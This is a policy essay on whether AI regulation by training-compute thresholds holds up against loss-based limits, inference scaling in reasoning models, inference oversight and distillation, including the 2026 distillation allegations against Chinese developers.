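In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring a model's loss directly. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as extra compute, so nobody has to estimate how much each contributed. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought this was an improvement on compute because much of the recent acceleration came from efficiency gains.

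OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. From these results, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This fits McCandlish's account of rapid gains from algorithms, but loss plotted against time doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

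Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, so a limit on loss would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Developers held back by the limit could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

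Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the second worry. A company could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large run, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted, or the algorithms could be stolen before then. They also explain how a developer could cheat. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because it would assign zero probability to words containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. They still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the standard later.

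A limit based only on pre-training loss would miss some capability gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a later model that reasons step by step, had roughly the same pre-training loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

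## Reasoning models and computing spent after pre-training

A reasoning model such as o3 reasons at length in writing before it answers. Much of its ability comes from compute used after pre-training. The developer uses more compute for reinforcement learning, and the model uses more inference compute on each question. The European and Californian thresholds count the compute used for reinforcement learning as training compute, but they do not count the compute used when customers run the model.

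### How developers train and use reasoning models

To train a reasoning model, a developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each problem many times and writes out its working, called a chain of thought. A program marks the answers. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the working that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to write worked solutions.

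OpenAI introduced the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to break down difficult steps, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one wasn't working. DeepSeek-R1 followed a few months later.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways of spending more inference compute on a question. The model can write a longer chain of thought (sequential scaling) or make several independent attempts (parallel scaling). Parallel scaling also requires a way to choose among the attempts. The simplest is a majority vote. Another is to have a second model score the attempts and keep the best.

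Parallel attempts help most when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a problem only once in every 100 attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. Without a checker, the correct answer may be somewhere among the 500, but a majority vote would probably miss it.

### Scores of o1 and o3

On AIME, a difficult American maths exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. Taking a vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The model's training compute was the same in all three cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

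OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem, but the model made many more attempts, and a selection procedure chose which to submit. The model scored 213 points, while random selection would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without the selection procedure, which was enough for a gold medal.

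In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a foundation that sets visual puzzles which people find easy, test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 puzzles at two levels of inference compute:

| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
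| Cost per puzzle | about $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

GPT-4o had scored 5%. Some of o3's lead may have come from its training, which included three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Comparing the two columns is a fairer test of inference compute because both show the same model. Using about 172 times as much computing raised the score by 12 percentage points, but it cost far more per puzzle than the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people to solve one. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

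### Larger budgets in 2026

Developers now often run reasoning models as agents, which use software tools over many steps and can use far more computing than o3 did on a puzzle. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated cyberattacks, one of them a 32-step takeover of a company's network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

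Newer models also did much better with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the network attack, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. In this test, the gain from using the newer model was much larger than the gain from using ten times as many tokens.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Reasoning methods also changed how much compute developers put into training. OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out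 earlier that year.

The essay does not calculate a total for either model. Its argument rests on what OpenAI had to gain. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. It illustrates this with round numbers:

- old method: $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training;
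- new method: $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and training problems than it had time for. It was under pressure to release a model because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 for nearly two years.

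If Epoch is right, a threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks, including coding. This comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch thinks that, with experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

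Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, because post-training could not keep using so little compute for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training in eight months, and further growth adds substantially to the total. xAI reportedly reached that point in July 2025 with Grok 4, which used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

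GPT-6 has since come out, but OpenAI does not usually publish its training compute, so the forecast is hard to check. The estimate of about 10^27 operations for today's leading models suggests that training runs did start growing again. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26, and some of those were at the frontier.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

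A year before o1, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied five techniques that let a developer use less compute in training and more in inference, or the reverse. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. They thought that combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude at most, except on tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably. On those tasks, a million times as much inference compute might replace a thousand times as much training compute.

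Suppose a developer can train a model with 10^26 operations that uses 10^15 operations per answer. It could instead train a model with 10^25 operations and match the first model's quality by using 20 times as much inference compute, or 2 × 10^16 operations per answer. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10^25 operations, and each answer costs an extra 1.9 × 10^16. The developer loses the saving after

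(9 × 10^25) / (1.9 × 10^16) ≈ 4.7 billion answers

A hundred million people asking one question a day would reach that number in 47 days, so for a popular chatbot the larger training run would use less computing overall. Answering 10,000 very hard questions would take only 1.9 × 10^20 extra operations, a tiny fraction of what the smaller training run saved.

Epoch AI finds that developers usually minimize total compute by dividing it about equally between training and inference. This follows if the two are roughly interchangeable, so that quality depends on their product. To reach a product of 10,000, a developer could use 100 units for each, or 200 in total. Using 1,000 for one and 10 for the other would give the same product but take 1,010 units.

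In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the 2023 rule against public test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. The essay gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

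The true exchange rate may be even more favorable to anyone trying to reduce training compute. Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens rather than operations, and a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters, so it does less arithmetic per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as Chinchilla's rule implies, the smaller model does about a third as much arithmetic per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the inference compute. But the training figures for many of these models are outside estimates, and the errors in them could easily be large enough to change the result.

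### Where extra inference stops helping

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off at large token budgets for models from every period since 2024, while AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because AISI's gains were logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in tokens producing roughly the same improvement. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens takes ten times as many extra tokens as going from 1 million to 10 million, so the return on each token falls steeply even if scores never level off.

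Newer models' scores also tend to level off at larger budgets. AISI reports that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little, and Ruiloba Portilla found that the budget that produced the top score had generally grown over time. A regulator who found in 2024 that a model's scores levelled off at a million tokens could not assume the same about its successor.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but each eventually gained less from a tenfold increase in budget than it had before. The study uses Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making separate attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in the number of attempts. This is because each of eleven such attempts is equally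 likely to be the best, so the best is ten times as likely to be among any ten of them as to be the one left out. An agent working in a single session eventually improves more slowly than this, and starting new sessions then works better.

The gains also differ greatly between tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger budgets than developers typically use in published tests improved performance a lot in advanced mathematics, expert-level questions and cyberattacks, but much less in health advice and software engineering. Results also vary within software engineering, where AISI found an improvement of about 25% on one set of tasks when it raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

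A model trained with less compute may also gain less from extra inference on hard problems, where inference would be most useful. OpenAI released two open reasoning models on the same day in 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that it gained about five times as much as the smaller one from additional tokens on SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on an easier test of customer service tasks. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that more inference cannot always make up for less training when problems are difficult.

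### Toby Ord's argument about thresholds

In February 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that inference scaling could break the whole approach of regulating AI by training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough formula for comparing models:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

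A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below both the European and American thresholds. If somebody gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, six times the American threshold.

The exchange rate is plausible, since Ruiloba Portilla's figures imply a factor of at least 0.7. It is less clear that one model can make good use of 10,000 times as much inference. Ord cites a chart on which o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, but these are different models, and better training must account for some of the improvement. ARC Prize compared o3 with itself across a 172-fold range of computing, which the formula would equate to about 37 times as much training.

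Ord recognised that the techniques of the time often reached a plateau, and in October of that year softened the argument. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that inference "complicates" the use of thresholds but that governments need not abandon them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. But thresholds could miss a smaller model that reaches a particular dangerous ability with enough inference compute.

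The second part of the argument is that developers can also use inference during training. A developer can run a reasoning model at great expense, keep its best answers, and train the next model to produce answers of that quality directly. The next model can then use extra inference to do better still, and the developer can repeat the process.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way in 2017. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those better moves. After 40 days the system had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

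Most uses of language lack Go's clear rules and undisputed winner. Ord thinks the process might level off quickly for language models, and noted in October 2025 that there was no sign yet of anyone making it work. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe it either, but found the conditions for it in place. Developers were building smaller models that were cheap to run, and the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling about 73-fold a year, though other calculations of that rate gave very different results.

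Much of this inference would count as training compute, at least under the European guidelines, which include the generation of private synthetic data. Ord worries that outsiders might not learn about the results. A company could improve its best model many times before selling it, and he argues that European oversight begins only when a model goes on the market. The Commission asks for notice before then, but it is unclear how far the Act covers testing before release. Ord wants companies to disclose their current capabilities and their plans for the near future. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to report on the risks of using models internally.

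### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord sees a basic problem with repairing the threshold by adding inference compute to it, because training compute is a property of the model while inference compute depends on what each user does with the model. The same model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

Ord suggests a second threshold instead. The rules would cover any model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, that has been post-trained to use a lot of inference compute. By the 0.7 formula, a model at the lower threshold would need about 700 times the usual inference compute to match one at 10^26. That is beyond the range of ARC Prize's test, but current agents may well be able to use that much on some tasks.

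If the estimated totals for the gpt-oss models are mostly pre-training, the rule would cover gpt-oss-120b, at about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, but not gpt-oss-20b, at about 5.5 × 10^23. That seems sensible, since the larger model scored higher at every token budget. The existing European and American thresholds would cover neither model.

The proposal has serious drawbacks, however. Most capable models are now trained for reasoning, so the lower threshold would in practice become the main one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a 10^24 FLOP training run costs about $700,000, so the rule would reach many small companies and some universities. Someone would also have to define what counts as training for high inference. A model without such training can still use a lot of inference by making thousands of attempts at a problem, if a program can check them. Ord concedes that the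 proposal is more complicated and less clear-cut than a single threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and, separately, post-training runs above 10^23. A limit on post-training would be simpler to apply than Ord's test of purpose because it only requires counting operations. But the institute wants to stop frontier development, and its limits would be far too strict for a government that only wants to examine frontier models.

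Another option is to test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account, and that the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold allows for this approach. SB 53 does not give California a similar power.

### Governing inference

Thresholds may not need much change, because large inference budgets are expensive and require chips that someone must supply. A company that uses 100 times as much computing per task can complete only 1% as many tasks with the same hardware. This limits how quickly a new ability could spread, and it makes a stolen model less useful to anyone who wants to run it at scale. Cloud companies can also see which customers use a lot of computing.

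This is a good answer for mass use, but not for a few important tasks. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize used to price o3, 100 million tokens would cost $8,000, which many criminal groups could afford. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, producing that many tokens takes at least

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

or less than a millionth of the European threshold. Nobody watching for large training runs would notice. Inference also doesn't need to happen in one place, so an operator can spread a larger job over several data centres. And the supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

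*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers how governments could oversee inference directly. It assesses 20 methods against the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and finds that the technology needed for 15 of them already exists commercially. The table gives some examples.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request, including those used for reasoning | In commercial use |
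| Identifying customers and keeping records of their requests | In commercial use |
| Limiting how much each customer can use | In commercial use |
| Confirming through secure hardware which model produced an answer | About 2–3 years away |
| Proving the same thing cryptographically | About 5–10 years away |
| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative |

Companies built the first three mainly to bill customers, prevent abuse and manage demand. A government could therefore require AI providers to report unusually large inference budgets without waiting for new technology. The reports would probably include many ordinary customers, because a programming agent working on a large project can also use millions of tokens. Monitoring individual requests is also much more intrusive than monitoring training runs, since it can reveal what people ask about.

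Ansari cautions that commercial use does not make a method reliable enough for regulation. The ratings assume a cooperative provider and a customer with limited skills, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The methods also depend on the customer using someone else's service. Anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own chips leaves no bill or other record with a provider, and can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

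## Distillation from stronger models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Since early 2025, American officials have worried more about companies that train on the outputs of a competitor's model. In both cases, the student's training compute excludes most of the work that produced the abilities it acquires.

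### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean of Google set out the basic method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In ordinary training, a language model learns only which token came next in a text. A teacher supplies more, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. Training reduces the student's loss:

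loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Very small probabilities hardly affect this sum, so Hinton and colleagues evened out the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities in the example become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities.

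Companies that sell access to a model usually withhold most of its next-token probabilities, so outsiders train on its written answers instead. They ask the teacher questions, discard the poor answers and train the student to predict the rest, one token at a time. A written answer carries less information per token than the full probabilities, but it can include the teacher's reasoning.

Training the student still takes six operations per parameter per token. A token from a frontier model adds the same amount to the total as a token from an ordinary web page, even if training the frontier model took 10^26 operations.

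### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which came out a few weeks earlier and took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the European threshold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices V3's 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each, or $5.576 million in total. This figure covers only V3's final training and leaves out staff, earlier research and failed experiments, but many commentators took it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000.

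Most of the evidence DeepSeek published about R1 concerns reinforcement learning. DeepSeek applied it to the pre-trained version of V3 without worked examples, which raised the model's score on AIME, an American maths exam, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning on problems with checkable answers.

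DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on one of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives percentage scores from DeepSeek's R1 paper. MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
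| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's outputs | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32B model won on all four tests, and it probably took very little computing to make. DeepSeek did not give the length of the examples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the training took

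6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to pre-train the model, so distillation added less than 0.05% to the total. A regulator who looked only at training compute could not have distinguished the distilled model from the original.

One comparison at one size doesn't show that small models generally learn poorly from reinforcement learning. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and reported an AIME score of 79.5%, level with R1. Alibaba did not fully explain how it had trained the model before the reinforcement learning, so QwQ-32B may also have learned from a stronger model's outputs.

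The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cleaner test. Alibaba started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and used 17,920 chip-hours. In a separate run from the same starting point, the model wrote its own answers and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. This raised the score to 74.4% and used 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth as many, not counting the compute used to create the teacher.

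### Training on a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They collected 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were well written, difficult and varied. One of Google's Gemini models supplied the reasoning and answers. They trained Alibaba's 32B Qwen model on these 1,000 examples for 26 minutes, using 16 H100 chips. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the training took about 10^19 operations, or 1/350,000 of the compute used to pre-train the model.

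The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The teacher scored 60.0%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the full improvement was from 8 correct answers to 17, but the model also gained about ten percentage points on GPQA Diamond. The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool produced an AIME score of 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 produced 53.3% and took more than 50 times as many chip-hours.

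A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so it is more likely that the model had learned the mathematics in pre-training and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length. Muennighoff and colleagues favour this explanation. If so, the training compute Alibaba had already used mattered a great deal, and the same examples would improve a model with weak pre-training very little. But this explanation also means that a model's scores can double without any visible change in its compute.

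Chinese researchers were doing similar work by November 2024. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The team turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and published a paper about the work.

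### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out, and in February 2026 it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still doing so. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures:

| Announced | Developers named | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
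|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million, April–June | about 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million, May–July | not given |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes the accounts as fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to American senators. The September figure overlaps with June's, so adding them would double-count. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted a total of nearly 200 million exchanges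 in five campaigns.

These numbers are large compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. But they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. An exchange is just a question and an answer, so the count doesn't show how many answers a developer trained on or how much its models improved as a result.

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that DeepSeek had used it for both V3 and R1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

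DeepSeek had addressed part of this a year earlier, in material that *Nature* published with the R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of V3's pre-training, but that many web pages contain answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the September allegations as groundless, called distillation a common and neutral technique, and noted that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

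### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific accusation concerned Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. Within days of K3's release in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3.

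Randy Xia, a Moonshot team member, replied that Fable was released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 from Fable's outputs, but a weaker one that it didn't use some of them in a late stage of training, since the s1 experiment needed only 26 minutes of computing for that step.

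Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. He credited its new architecture, which Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous Kimi. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was otherwise critical of K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. His view carries some weight because he works for a competitor. Moonshot may have used Claude's outputs, but the public evidence doesn't show that K3 depended on them.

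### What happened when access tightened

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and by October 2026 the American government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distilling models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The main response has come from AI companies, which have made their models harder to distil.

These safeguards have produced some indirect evidence of how much distillation matters. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the model is late, partly because of the safeguards, and that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push it into 2027. The report relies on anonymous sources, one of whom gave the explanation for the delay. If that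 explanation is right, distillation was probably speeding up the model's development.

On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The Z.AI case fits the second view a little better, since the company credited the model's performance to its design.

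### Whether the teacher's compute should count

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^26 operations, then uses it to train a student model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The student may have much of the teacher's ability with about a thirtieth of the training compute. One could account for this by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, compared distillation with ordinary training for small models on the same compute budget. It found that distillation gives a better result when the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but ordinary training is better when the developer also has to train the teacher and wants only one student. Much of distillation's advantage therefore comes from compute already used to train the teacher, which the student's total leaves out.

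Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would give a poor guide to what the student can do. The smallest of DeepSeek's students, with 1.5 billion parameters, took roughly 1.7 × 10^23 operations to train. Adding V3's compute would multiply that by about 20, although the model answers only a third of the GPQA questions correctly. The same amount would be added whether a student learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers or a hundred million. And if the public web is full of AI-written text, as DeepSeek said, nearly every new model has learned something from a stronger one. Most developers also could not find out how much compute the teacher used.

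The European guidelines leave out the teacher's training and count only the generation of its answers, if these stay private. That amount is usually tiny. If R1 wrote 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, with 37 billion parameters active, generating them took

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

or about one part in 11,000 of V3's training. Even if DeepSeek threw away nine examples for each one it kept, the figure would be only 3 × 10^21.

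The guidelines count an earlier model's training if the new model uses its parameters. The Center for Data Innovation lists several other ways to derive a small model from a large one, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. A company that pruned a model trained with 10^26 operations would apparently have to count all of them, while a company that distilled the same model could ignore them. The rule is easy to apply because a developer knows whose parameters it started with, but the two small models might be equally capable. The Commission could still designate the distilled model based on its capabilities.

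New York's original RAISE Act treated some models distilled from frontier models as frontier models themselves, instead of adding up the two totals. The law firm Jones Walker explains that distillation here meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. According to Alston Privacy, another law firm's blog, the clause applied if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

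At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for 2.5 million hours on an H100, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The clause therefore worked much like a lower compute threshold for distilled models. It would not have covered models like DeepSeek's 32B student, which took about $2,000 of computing to distil on the assumptions above. It also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a company that only distilled other developers' models would have been exempt. In practice, it would mostly have covered the smaller models that leading companies make from their own large ones.

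The clause might not have covered K3 either, even if every allegation were true. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may well be larger than the Anthropic model it was allegedly trained to imitate. Outsiders could not have checked, because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

The legislature dropped the clause in amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. New York lost little protection because the clause was so narrow. But the basic idea was sound, since a model distilled from a frontier model deserves closer scrutiny whatever its compute. A workable version would have needed a much lower cost limit, or none, and some way to identify the teacher model.

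### Whether students stay behind their teachers

All six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on the tests in its paper. An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found a larger gap. Its models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student can do worse with a stronger teacher if the teacher is too far beyond what the student can match.

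A student model can still overtake its teacher if its developer adds something else, such as reinforcement learning, better data or answers from several teachers. Distillation then gives the developer a cheaper starting point. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The Chinese researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

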